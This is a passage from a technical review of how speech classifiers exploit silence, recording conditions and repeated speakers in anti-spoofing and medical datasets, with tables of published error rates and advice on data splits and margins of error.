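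The next edition, *ASVspoof 5* (2024), draws on the English part of Multilingual LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings of varying quality. It again uses different speakers and attacks for training, development and evaluation. The new source ends the dependence on VCTK and its studio, but the silence in bona fide and spoofed files can still differ, because it depends on how the files are cut.

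### When silence is real evidence

Text-to-speech programs do tend to produce short silences, but a short silence is not reliable evidence of synthesis, because the cue depends just as much on the real recordings. Elabid and Arar also measured In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech by public figures from publicly available sources. Its median leading silence was 0.00 seconds for bona fide files and 0.24 seconds for spoofed ones, the reverse of the pattern in the benchmark. Simple classifiers trained on silence lengths in the 2019 data had EERs of 49% to 58% on this collection, so they were at best about as good as guessing.

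In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared two cues, the share of silence in a file and the sound within that silence, across the spoofing programs of the 2019 benchmark. They first scored files only by their share of silence. The EER was below 8% for each of the ten text-to-speech programs in the evaluation set. For the three voice-conversion programs it was 46% to 47%, close to guessing, because converted speech has about as much silence as real speech.

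They then masked the speech and trained detectors on the silence alone. One detector, a convolutional network called SENet, had EERs of 6%, 13% and 20% on the three voice-conversion programs. The timing of the pauses could hardly have helped it there, so it must have used their sound. Pauses in real speech contain breaths, lip sounds and steady background noise. Some programs omit some of these sounds, and others add faint bursts where they join pieces of sound. Detectors are supposed to find such traces, because the spoofing process itself produces them.

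Müller and colleagues therefore agree with the organisers of the 2021 competition that detectors may use the content of silence but should not benefit from its length. Müller and colleagues want datasets to keep the silence and distribute it evenly between real and fake speech. For the 2017 replay data, Chettri and colleagues instead recommend discarding everything before and after the utterance, because they found most of the artefacts there.

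There are two reasons to be cautious even about the content of the silence. First, an attacker can change it easily. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes an attack on detectors that look for digital zeros, in which the attacker replaces the zeros with recorded room tone. Second, what a detector learns from the pauses in one dataset may not hold elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on the 2019 data and tested them on the 2015 benchmark. SENet's EER fell from 45.1% to 13.2% when the researchers replaced all silence with zeros. The change made almost no difference for AASIST, which works from the raw waveform (1.99% and 2.02%). SENet had evidently learned details of the 2019 pauses that misled it on other recordings, although some of what it learned from the 2019 data was real evidence of conversion.

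So the length of the silence is a shortcut, but its content can be either evidence or a shortcut. Researchers have to test detectors on recordings from other sources to find out which.

### Why trimming does not measure the shortcut

Trimming the silence removes both its length and its content, and gives a detector trained on whole files a kind of input that was not in its training data. Any of these three changes can raise the error rate, so the large increases in the 2019 studies do not measure the shortcut alone. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues separate some of the effects. The table gives the EERs of their three detectors on the 2019 evaluation set.

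| Treatment of silence | SENet | LCNN | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 1.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| Cut from test files only | 25.5% | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| Cut from training and test files | 20.1% | 26.4% | 21.0% |
| Replaced with zeros, length kept | 3.4% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Kept, with speech masked | 6.2% | 18.5% | 11.2% |

Cutting the silence from the test files raised SENet's error rate by about 24 percentage points. Retraining on cut files recovered 5 of them, which is roughly the part due to unfamiliar input. The other 19 reflect lost information, but the table does not show how much of this came from the silence's length and how much from its content. Replacing the silence with zeros raised the error by only 2.3 points, but the length was still available and could make up for the missing content. Testing the content alone would require an experiment, missing here, in which both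 classes have equally long silences with their original sound. For LCNN, another convolutional network, zeros lowered the error, because relying on the content of the training silences had led to mistakes on some unfamiliar attacks.

The outcome also depends on the trimming tool's settings. Zhang and colleagues repeated the retraining with their VAD classifying audio in windows of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds, and SENet's EER was 20.1%, 14.1% and 8.7% respectively. Longer windows left more silence in the files, so a figure for "performance without silence" is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how much silence was left.

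More targeted experiments can help. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) alters non-speech segments and padding separately. Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues have developed a regression method to estimate the influence of such cues.

### WavLM before and after trimming

Many newer detectors build on self-supervised speech models, which process audio in a stack of layers that each produce their own embedding. Researchers often train a small classifier on each layer and rank the layers by error rate to find where the network represents traces of synthesis. If they use the 2019 benchmark, the ranking may partly reflect how much each layer helps a classifier exploit silence.

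Elabid and Arar tested this in November 2026 with WavLM Base, a self-supervised model with 12 layers. They kept the network fixed and trained classifiers on each layer, once with the original 2019 files and once with the silence trimmed from both ends. They tested every classifier on both kinds of file. The trimming removed audio at the ends that was more than 40 dB below the file's loudest part, but kept pauses within the speech. The EERs for layer 4 were as follows.

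| Classifier trained on | Tested on original files | Tested on trimmed files |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trimmed files | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Removing the silence from only the test files raises the error by 6.3 points, as the first row shows. Trimming the training files as well reduces that increase to 4.5 points. The second row shows that a classifier trained without silence makes little use of it when the test files contain it. Trimming only the test files raised the error at every layer of the network, by between 6.3 and 19.9 points.

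Removing silence partly changed the ranking of the layers. Elabid and Arar compared the rankings with and without silence using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. On the 2019 evaluation set τ was 0.58, meaning that of the 66 pairs formed by the twelve layers, 52 kept their order and 14 were reversed. Layer 5 remained the best. The first two layers fell furthest when the classifier received both the average and the spread of each embedding value over time, the first from sixth place to twelfth and the second from fifth to tenth. On In-the-Wild the rankings agreed better, with τ between 0.73 and 0.76, and layer 4 remained the best.

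Performance probably fell for the early layers because they gave the classifier less evidence, other than silence, that worked on new attacks. They were not the only layers with information about silence, since a linear probe could predict the length of the leading silence about equally well from every layer.

This trimming left some of the shortcut in place, since a classifier that used only the remaining silence still had an EER of 33% to 36% on the evaluation set. Elabid and Arar therefore repeated the experiment with stricter thresholds of 20 and 15 dB. Agreement between the rankings fell to a τ of 0.36 to 0.48, and at 15 dB, layer 6 replaced layer 5 as the best on the evaluation set. But trimming at that threshold removed a median of 54% of each bona fide file, probably including some quiet speech and breaths, so the further changes may not be due to silence alone.

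Padding a file with zeros at the end also changes the embedding of the speech, because the first stage of WavLM Base rescales its values using averages over the whole file. On a sample of untrimmed training files, padding to four seconds changed the layer 4 values by 31% of their average size. The researchers therefore processed each file at its own length.

On In-the-Wild, where the difference in silence runs the other way, trimming often helped. Trimming both the training and the test files lowered the EER for layer 4 from 18.3% to 15.1%, although with only 54 speakers in each class, the margin of error just includes no change. At layers 6, 8 and 9, training on trimmed files lowered the error by 2.5 to 5.4 points even when the test files were left untrimmed, and these margins of error exclude zero. The same treatment raised the error on the 2019 evaluation set at every layer, so a developer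 who chose between the two classifiers by their benchmark scores would have kept the one trained on untrimmed files, which did worse on In-the-Wild's recordings of public figures.

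## Do medical speech classifiers detect the illness or the recording conditions?

In several widely used medical datasets, a classifier can predict the diagnosis from the stretches where nobody speaks, and in one dataset it does so almost perfectly. Researchers train classifiers to detect Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, depression and other conditions from short recordings, mainly because recording a voice is cheap and painless. Their datasets often have fewer than 300 speakers, and some come from projects with other aims. The people who made them did not always record patients and healthy volunteers (the controls) under the same conditions.

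### Silence in the Pitt corpus

The Pitt corpus, which dates from the 1980s, is the most widely used English dataset for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Patients and controls describe a drawing called the Cookie Theft while an interviewer prompts them. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the first 35 seconds of each recording and tested it on recordings of other people. It was 97.2% accurate. The same method reached only 80.7% and 77.7% on ADReSS and ADReSSo, two competition datasets that contain Pitt recordings with the noise reduced and the volume evened out. It reached 81% on a Mandarin corpus that uses the same picture.

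This gap made Liu and colleagues suspicious, so they used the time stamps in the transcripts to separate the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silences. They trained a model on participants' speech and tested it on interviewers' speech. On the Pitt corpus, it still gave the participant's correct diagnosis in 83.1% of cases, compared with 64.1% on the Mandarin corpus. Interviewers may speak differently to someone who is struggling, which could explain part of both figures. But the Pitt model was trained without interviewer speech, so it probably used something that both voices in a recording share, such as the room or the recorder. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they tested only on interviews with people outside the training set. If the test included people from the training set, the model could have recognised some recordings by their background.

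Next they joined the silences of each recording into one clip, and trained and tested a model on these clips alone. Its accuracy was 98.9%, or about three errors in 260 recordings. Finally, they reduced the steady background noise, scaled every file to the same peak volume, and repeated the experiments.

| Input to wav2vec 2.0 | Pitt, original | Pitt, processed | Mandarin, original | Mandarin, processed |
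|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% | 58.8% |

The processing hardly changed the Mandarin results, which suggests that it left the useful cues in the speech largely intact. Background noise therefore probably caused most of the 15-point drop on the whole Pitt recordings. The 63.1% accuracy on processed silence is about what a program would achieve by always answering "Alzheimer's", because Liu and colleagues used one recording each from 168 people with Alzheimer's and 99 controls.

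The Mandarin silences are a weaker comparison than they appear in the table, because the experiment used only 65 of them, compared with 260 from Pitt. However, the cue in the Pitt silences is not specific to one network. Simpler classifiers using 6,373 standard acoustic measurements reached up to 87.6% on those silences and at most 55.5% on the Mandarin ones.

### What noise removal leaves behind

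Even the 82% may not measure the illness alone. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) reports that the non-speech segments of ADReSSo still predicted the diagnosis, with an AUC of up to 0.66 (guessing gives 0.5). Neither the organisers' noise removal nor two other audio-processing methods reliably lowered this figure.

One possible cause was the bit-rate setting of the MP3 files. Sixteen of the 77 controls had recordings with a constant bit rate, and none of the patients did. A classifier that recognised those 16 and guessed for everyone else would have an AUC of about 0.60, so this difference alone could account for much of the result. But the setting affects the audio most clearly between 14,000 and 16,000 Hz. The researchers resampled the audio to 16,000 samples per second, which removes everything above 8,000 Hz, so the classifiers would have had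 to use fainter traces at lower frequencies.

Noise removal can also create a new shortcut, because the distortion it adds depends on the noise it removes. In *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave each of four emotions its own background noise, 20 dB weaker than the speech. Two classifiers trained and tested on denoised versions of these recordings were right about 76% of the time. The same type of classifier was right 59.3% of the time on recordings that had never contained the noise. The extra accuracy must come from traces that the denoising left or added.

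A test on new recordings is more favourable to the original Pitt data. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the original and denoised versions, then tested them on 56 recordings of other people describing the same picture under different recording conditions. The classifier trained on the original recordings did best, with a macro-F1 (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for patients and controls) of 0.74. Those trained on denoised data did worse, although some had scored higher on their own test sets. With so few recordings the margin of error is around 0.11, but a classifier that used only Pitt's background noise should have scored close to 0.5.

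Sun and colleagues found that the original recordings gave no advantage on Pitt's own test set, whereas Liu and colleagues found a 15-point gap. This may be because Sun and colleagues kept the pretrained network fixed, while Liu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, which allowed it to adapt to the noise.

Noise can change a classifier's decisions even in a dataset where it does not reveal the diagnosis. In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in estimated noise level between patients and controls in the ADReSSo dataset. They trained classifiers on the layers of HuBERT and then added noise or echo to the recordings. Noise reversed up to 51% of the decisions on whole recordings. That maximum came from the first layer, where echo reversed 8%; the classifier was most accurate at the twelfth layer. Since noise level did not separate the groups,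 this looks more like domain shift than a shortcut. Developers therefore cannot rule out this sensitivity to noise by checking that both groups have equally noisy recordings.

### Dysarthria: UA-Speech and TORGO

Before the work on Pitt, researchers had found a similar problem in recordings of dysarthria, a disorder in which nervous system damage impairs control of the speech muscles. *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases* (Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi, 2022) examined two corpora meant for developing speech recognisers that had become common test sets for detecting the disorder. UA-Speech has 15 speakers with cerebral palsy and 13 controls. The TORGO subset it used has seven patients with cerebral palsy or the motor neurone disease ALS, and seven controls.

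The patients' recordings were noisier in both corpora. In UA-Speech, the speech was on average an estimated 7.6 dB weaker than the noise for patients and 3.7 dB stronger for controls. In TORGO, it was 4.0 dB weaker for patients and 2.1 dB stronger for controls. The estimates varied widely within each group.

Schu and colleagues trained seven types of classifier, once on the speech segments and once on the non-speech segments. For each test, they left out one speaker, trained on all the others, and classified the left-out speaker by majority vote over that speaker's clips. The table gives the percentage of speakers classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

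| Classifier | UA-Speech, speech | UA-Speech, non-speech | TORGO, speech | TORGO, non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,373 acoustic measurements | 81.0 | 84.5 | 60.0 | 82.2 |
| Summary of the spectrum (MFCCs) | 81.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 88.9 |
| Sparsity of the spectrum | 94.0 | 96.4 | 73.3 | 93.3 |
| Convolutional network | 95.2 | 97.6 | 53.3 | 77.8 |
| Autoencoder network | 98.8 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
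| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 95.2 | 97.6 | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0, fixed | 54.8 | 58.3 | 55.6 | 57.8 |

Each speaker in UA-Speech accounts for 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, so most of the differences between the corpus's two columns amount to one speaker or less. They don't show that silence works better than speech. But six of the seven classifiers labelled at least 84.5% of speakers correctly from silence alone, so a high score on this corpus is poor evidence that a classifier detects dysarthria.

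On TORGO, five classifiers scored 20 to 29 points higher with only the non-speech audio than with the speech. Each speaker counts for about 7 points, so these gaps correspond to three or four people. The non-speech classifiers also had more audio, about 125 seconds per speaker compared with 76 seconds of speech.

The fixed wav2vec 2.0 network did little better than guessing throughout. Schu and colleagues attribute this to its training on a large amount of noisy speech, which should make its embeddings less sensitive to noise. However, the classifier did just as badly on speech, so its low score without speech doesn't show that it used the voice. Fine-tuning made it perform as well as the others on UA-Speech but not on TORGO, which probably has too little audio for fine-tuning to work as well.

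### One test on five corpora

In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma extended the test to five corpora: TORGO, DAIC-WOZ (interviews for detecting depression), NeuroVoz and MDVR-KCL (both Parkinson's disease), and UCLASS (stuttering). UCLASS has no controls, so for that corpus they predicted the recording site, for example a clinic or University College London.

They gave the classifiers the first second of each file, the non-speech segments joined together, or the whole recording. They represented the audio with one of two sets of acoustic measurements or with wav2vec 2.0 embeddings, and trained on about 80% of the speakers. Their measure, the weighted F1, is the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. The table gives the range of scores across the three representations, before any noise removal.

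| Corpus | Test speakers (approx.) | First second | Non-speech | Whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 3 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.72–0.87 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 55 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.66–0.75 |
| NeuroVoz | 22 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.69–0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL | 7 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.74–0.87 |
| UCLASS (site) | 26 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.68–0.85 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that non-speech cues may substantially influence the results on these datasets, but stress that disorder-related speech could still contribute. The evidence for non-speech cues is strongest for UCLASS and TORGO, where the non-speech segments scored higher than the whole recording with all three descriptions. The highest score for predicting the site, 0.89, came from non-speech segments and wav2vec 2.0. A stuttering detector would not necessarily use the site, which would help it only if people who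 stutter and controls came from different sites in the training data.

The TORGO scores agree with the results of Schu and colleagues, but the scores come from about three test speakers. Even many clips from so few people are weak evidence of how well the classifier would do on a new speaker.

The MDVR-KCL results, by contrast, are what a classifier that relies on speech should produce. The non-speech scores are close to 0.5, about what guessing would give, and the scores for whole recordings are much higher. After noise removal, one of the three non-speech scores rose from 0.52 to 0.87 while the others stayed at 0.60 or below. This rise is probably due to chance, since the test included only about seven people.

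The DAIC-WOZ scores look respectable only because 209 of the 275 participants are not depressed. A program that always answered "not depressed" would have an F1 of 0.86 for that group and 0 for the depressed group, giving a weighted average of 0.66. The lowest score for each input is no better than this, and the best is 0.09 higher. The first second and the whole interview also gave identical scores with each of the three descriptions, which neither speech nor recording conditions readily explain.

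DAIC-WOZ contains a well-documented shortcut in the interviewer's questions. An animated character called Ellie, controlled by a person in another room, conducts the interviews with 191 fixed prompts. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained text classifiers on transcripts of either Ellie's side or the participant's side. On 35 test interviews, the better of two designs had a macro-F1 of 0.88 with Ellie's words alone and 0.85 with the participant's. Ellie asks follow-up questions when someone reports a past diagnosis of depression, and the classifier relied mainly on that part of the interview. An audio classifier given the whole file also receives these questions.

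The first second of a recording can be used to test for artefacts only if nobody speaks in it. That was true of 85% of TORGO files and 84% of DAIC-WOZ files, but only 10% of NeuroVoz files, so the first second in NeuroVoz could contain enough of the voice for a classifier to use. The non-speech scores for NeuroVoz are harder to explain, because its makers report recording everyone with the same equipment and in the same surroundings. Those scores could reflect an unnoticed difference in recording, or traces of the patients themselves in the pauses.

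### Loudness and noise removal on TORGO

Jouaiti and Ma also tried to identify the cue in TORGO. They calculated Shapley values, which assign each input feature a share of a prediction, and found that loudness was the most important feature. Loudness depends on the microphone's distance and the recording level, so they suspected a shortcut and scaled the files to the same average energy. The F1 barely changed, rising from 0.82 to 0.83 for both whole recordings and the first second, and from 0.90 to 0.92 for non-speech segments.

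The classifier now relied on other measurements, such as variation in a resonance of the vocal tract when the input was the whole recording, so it did not need loudness. Scaling a whole file also does not change the ratio of speech to noise, so it could not remove the difference that Schu and colleagues had measured.

Noise removal had more effect, lowering the non-speech scores on TORGO to 0.71–0.74 but raising the whole-recording scores to 0.84–0.91. On Pitt, similar processing had lowered both. The whole TORGO recordings may therefore contain real evidence of dysarthria that the noise had obscured, or the denoiser may have distorted the noisier patients' speech in a recognisable way. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

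### Breaths, leaked speech and real pauses

Some speech may have leaked into the "silence" in these experiments. Jouaiti and Ma separated speech from silence with a voice activity detector, and Schu and colleagues used the timings from a speech recogniser. Recognisers make more mistakes on dysarthric speech, so more speech may have leaked into the patients' "silence" than into the controls'. Dysarthria can also affect breathing, so a breath in a pause would be legitimate evidence of it.

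Leaked speech is unlikely to explain the largest effects. If fragments of the voice had revealed the diagnosis, classifiers should have done at least as well with the full speech, but on TORGO most did far worse. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* checked for leakage directly, using a Spanish Alzheimer's dataset in which a human annotator had marked all speech, including coughs, laughs and filled pauses. Non-speech segments chosen from these marks predicted the diagnosis about as well as those chosen by a VAD, with a mean AUC of up to 0.75. The likely cause was equipment, since 16 of the 21 patients but only 2 of the 18 controls had recordings at the lowest sample rate.

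Pause length is a more serious complication, because people with dementia may pause more while they search for words. Liu and colleagues tried to exclude this information by joining the silences and using at most 35 seconds of them. But each join can leave a small jump in the sound, and a clip made of many short pauses has more joins than one made of a few long ones, which might help a classifier somewhat. The joins would not explain why accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1% after noise reduction and volume scaling, which don't change the length of the pauses.

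Pauses are not a dependable sign of illness across datasets. *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 speech and language features in four corpora, one English and three Mandarin. The share of silence was higher in people with cognitive impairment in three corpora and lower in the fourth, which mixes picture description with conversation and a fluency test. Of the 70 features, 59 changed direction between corpora. A classifier that has learned to associate more silence with dementia may therefore be using real evidence in one speaking task but be wrong in another.

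A high score on silence does not show how much a classifier trained on whole recordings uses cues from the recording conditions. For Pitt, the interviewer test and the effect of noise reduction on whole recordings come closer to showing this. A silence score near chance does not rule out such cues either, because differences between microphones may be much easier to detect in speech than in a quiet pause. The silence test is still a quick way to spot a possible problem, and Gauder, Riera and colleagues (2026), in *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets*, have released software for it.

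### A patient recorded on other equipment

Suppose a clinic buys a dysarthria detector trained on UA-Speech, where patients' recordings are noisier than those of healthy speakers. If the detector learned that difference, it will tend to flag healthy people who call from a noisy kitchen and miss patients recorded in a quiet room. The clinic can't detect this problem from the published accuracy, because that was measured on the same collection.

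Amiri and Kodrasi (2024), in *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, measured how much a classifier's performance can drop. They took clean recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 controls and added a different background noise to each group, for example from a kitchen and a living room. They trained two kinds of network on the noisy recordings and tested them on speakers not in the training data, with and without the noise.

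| Noise in the training data | Network | Test with the same noise | Clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB below speech in both groups | Convolutional | 99.9% | 54.1% |
| | wav2vec 2.0 | 98.1% | 70.3% |
| 40 dB below speech in both groups | Convolutional | 84.8% | 77.2% |
| | wav2vec 2.0 | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| 20 dB below for controls, 40 dB for patients | Convolutional | 99.5% | 51.3% |
| | wav2vec 2.0 | 95.5% | 53.6% |

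The voices contained usable evidence, since both networks classified more than three quarters of the clean recordings correctly when the noise in training was very faint. With stronger noise, the convolutional network's accuracy on the clean recordings fell almost to chance, while its accuracy on the matching test set rose to nearly 100%. In the last condition, the patients had the better recordings, as may happen when a hospital takes special care with their recordings, and both networks scored close to chance on clean speech.

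Tests across real corpora also show large drops, but their causes are harder to separate. Lu and colleagues trained classifiers on three of their four corpora and tested them on the fourth. When Pitt was the test corpus, classifiers using wav2vec 2.0 embeddings had AUCs of 0.50 and 0.57, depending on the layer. A classifier based on the transcripts reached 0.74, so the words still carried information about the diagnosis. But Pitt is in English and the three training corpora were all in Mandarin, so for the acoustic classifiers the language changed along with the rooms and microphones.

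## How do repeated speakers, sessions and sources mislead a model and its test?

A speech dataset with thousands of clips may come from only a few dozen people, because researchers record each person many times or cut long recordings into short pieces. Clips from one person share a voice, and often a microphone, a room and a day. Such data are clustered, meaning that many clips share a speaker, session, site or source and so are not independent. A model can learn to recognise the cluster, such as one person's voice, and use it as a stand-in for the label. If clips from one cluster are in both the training set and the test set, this shortcut raises the model's test score.

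### Recognising the patient instead of the illness

Suppose ten patients and ten healthy people each contribute 100 clips, and a developer picks 20% of the clips at random for testing. Each test clip then has about 80 training clips in the same voice. A program could find the most similar voice in the training set and copy its label. It would be right almost every time, even if someone had assigned the diagnoses by coin toss, but it would do no better than guessing on a new person. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* uses a permutation test to measure this effect in studies of Parkinson's disease.

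Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how having the same speakers in the training and test sets affects accuracy in detecting depression. They cut the participants' speech from DAIC-WOZ interviews with 189 people into 6,545 segments, set aside 38 people, and used half of those people's segments as the test set. One training set had 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. A second was the same size but included the test speakers' other 714 segments. A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 network classified 58.7% of the test segments correctly after training on the first set and 97.7% after training on the second.

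The lower figure is hardly better than the score from giving every test segment the same label. Another of their models had an accuracy of 54.76% and an F1 of 0.7077 with both training sets, exactly what a program would get by giving all 714 test segments the more common label.

The experiment cannot separate the voice from the session, because each participant gave only one interview. Each test speaker's training and test segments therefore came from the same microphone and room, and the network could have recognised those instead of the voice. To find out which, researchers would need to record each person on several days with different equipment.

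Yeh and colleagues describe the second training set as a simulation of repeated diagnosis, where a clinic already has earlier recordings of a patient. But a real follow-up checks whether the patient's condition has changed. A model that had linked the patient's voice to a diagnosis would repeat the old diagnosis, and a test within a single interview cannot reveal that error because the label never changes.

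### Random and speaker-disjoint splits compared

A speaker-disjoint split puts all of a person's clips in either the training set or the test set. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, compared it with a random split for Parkinson's disease, and Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did so for emotions. Two papers with other aims make the same comparison for word recognition. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) covers single spoken commands, and Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *WAXAL*, cover transcription in 13 African languages.

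| Task and measure | Model | Random split | Speaker-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease, AUC | Logistic regression | 0.892 | 0.780 |
| Emotion, SAVEE (4 speakers), accuracy | Convolutional network | 88.1% | 25.0% |
| Emotion, EARS (107 speakers), accuracy | EmoFormer | 80.4% | 49.6% |
| Emotion, EMO-DB (10 speakers), accuracy | wav2vec 2.0, fixed | 96.8% | 89.9% |
| Single words, accuracy | Speech transmission network | 92.5% | 93.1% |
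| Transcription, word error rate | Whisper Large-v3, fine-tuned | 46.1% | 48.1% |

The Parkinson's dataset has 195 recordings of sustained vowels from 24 patients and eight healthy people. The fall in AUC may not be entirely due to the speakers, because the two conditions also differed in class weighting and data splitting. *Detecting Parkinson's disease from sustained phonation and speech signals* lists accuracies of 91.4% to 100% from earlier studies of this dataset, and notes that some did not state whether they kept each person's recordings together.

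Datta and Miranda Soberanis also tried to predict the severity of the disease from about 140 home recordings by each of 42 patients. With a random split, the model explained 10.5% of the variation in severity (R² = 0.105). With a speaker-disjoint split, R² was −0.037, meaning the model did worse than predicting the average severity for everyone.

Sharing speakers between training and test helps emotion recognition models in a different way. In the acted datasets, each actor performs every emotion, so recognising the voice does not by itself reveal the label. But a model can learn how one actor sounds when angry, which helps only with that actor. Without this overlap, accuracy fell in all 21 combinations of model and dataset that Baah-Mensah and Owusu tested, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points.

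Part of this drop has other causes. Several models trained on altered copies of the clips, such as ones with added noise or a shifted pitch, and the random split put copies of the same recording in both the training and test sets. EARS seems to have only one clip per person for each emotion (749 clips, 107 people, seven emotions), so the copies probably account for much of the drop there. The fixed wav2vec 2.0 network used no copies and still lost 6.9 to 25.7 points. On SAVEE, a speaker-disjoint split also leaves at most three speakers to train on, so a model could easily fail on a new speaker for that reason alone.

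The choice of split hardly affected word recognition. Each person says many different words, so knowing the voice helps little in predicting the transcript. These datasets also have many speakers, about 2,100 for the single words and between 165 and 240 for each African language. The two transcription figures come from different test clips, so the two-point difference between them may not be due to shared speakers.

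Recordings of the same sentence can form a cluster too. Atmaja and Sasou (2022), in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, found that emotion recognisers did worse on new sentences than on new speakers. However, splitting by sentence alone gave worse results than splitting by both sentence and speaker. Leakage cannot explain this, because splitting by both leaves less to leak, so the splits must have differed in some other way.

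### Which clips belong together?

A split by speaker does not necessarily separate sessions or sources, and a split by session may leave the same people on both sides.

| Split | Clips that stay together | What training and test data can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Voice, session, site, source |
| Session-disjoint | All from one recording or visit | Voices from other visits, site |
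| Speaker-disjoint | All from one person | Room, device, site, sentences |
| Source-disjoint | All from one site, uploader or corpus | Whatever the sources have in common |

*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when someone on the telephone has finished speaking, shows why repeated speakers and repeated sessions are different problems. It reports that a release of an existing corpus had 511 of its 545 recordings in both the training and the evaluation set. A detector could therefore learn to recognise a recording instead of the melody and rhythm of speech. *TamilEOT* keeps all clips from a call in the same set. But about half of its clips come from call-centre agents, who take many calls, so the same agents' voices are probably in both sets.

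A model can also learn to recognise the recording session instead of the speaker. Lepage and Dehak (2025), in *SSPS*, trained networks to recognise voices without speaker labels. The usual method takes two pieces of one recording as examples of the same voice, but those pieces also share a microphone and a room, so the network can match them by the recording conditions. One training method, SimCLR, had an equal error rate (EER) of 6.30% with such pairs and 1.72% with pairs from different recordings of the same person.

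Pairs taken from different recordings also expose the network to more of a voice's natural variation, which could explain some of the improvement. However, *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) found that embeddings trained on these pairs contained less information about the source recording, as expected if the network had previously relied on that information.

In collections from the internet, the source is often the person who uploaded the clips. *FSD50K* (2020), which describes a dataset of everyday sounds, notes that one uploader's clips may share an object, a place or recording equipment. For example, one person may upload several recordings of the same pet. Keeping all of an uploader's clips in either the training set or the test set makes the test a better guide to performance on new material.

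The right split depends on how people will use the system. Saeb and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that a model for diagnosing new patients needs to be tested on new patients. Ferrer and colleagues extend this to recording conditions, and advise testing in a variety of unfamiliar conditions if people will use the system in them.

### Why 2,000 clips can count as 40

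Even with a suitable split, a test set can contain much less information than its number of clips suggests. If a classifier handles one person's voice badly, it will probably get most of that person's clips wrong, so the hundredth clip adds little information beyond the first few.

Statisticians express this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the average score. It equals 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of clips per speaker and r is the correlation between whether the classifier is right on one clip and whether it is right on another from the same speaker. The correlation is 0 if success on one clip is unrelated to success on the speaker's other clips, and 1 if the classifier always gets either all or none of a speaker's clips right. Dividing the number of clips by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent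 clips that would give an equally precise result.

With 20 speakers, 100 clips each and a within-speaker correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 2,000 clips therefore provide about as much information as 2,000 / 50.5 ≈ 40 independent clips.

| Speakers | Clips per speaker | Correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 2,000 |
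| 20 | 100 | 0.1 | 10.9 | 183 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 40 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500.5 | 40 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 364 |

If a classifier is right on 80% of 2,000 test clips from 20 people, treating the clips as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points. With an effective sample size of 40, the margin is about 12 points. Recording ten times as many clips from the same people would add almost no information, but spreading the 2,000 clips over 200 people would make the test about nine times as informative.

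Ferrer and colleagues recommend bootstrapping to estimate this margin. A program repeatedly draws a new test set from the old one, with replacement, and calculates the score each time. The spread of these scores gives the margin of error. Drawing single clips makes the margin too narrow, so the program should draw speakers, each with all their clips.

A classifier can get a perfect score by luck when its test set has very few speakers. If it guesses between two equally likely labels for each speaker and gives that label to all of the speaker's clips, it has a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) of getting all three speakers in a test set right. A researcher who tried eight such classifiers, each guessing independently, would have a 66% chance of seeing at least one perfect score. Jouaiti and Ma's tests on TORGO had about three speakers.

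### When patients and controls sit in different rooms

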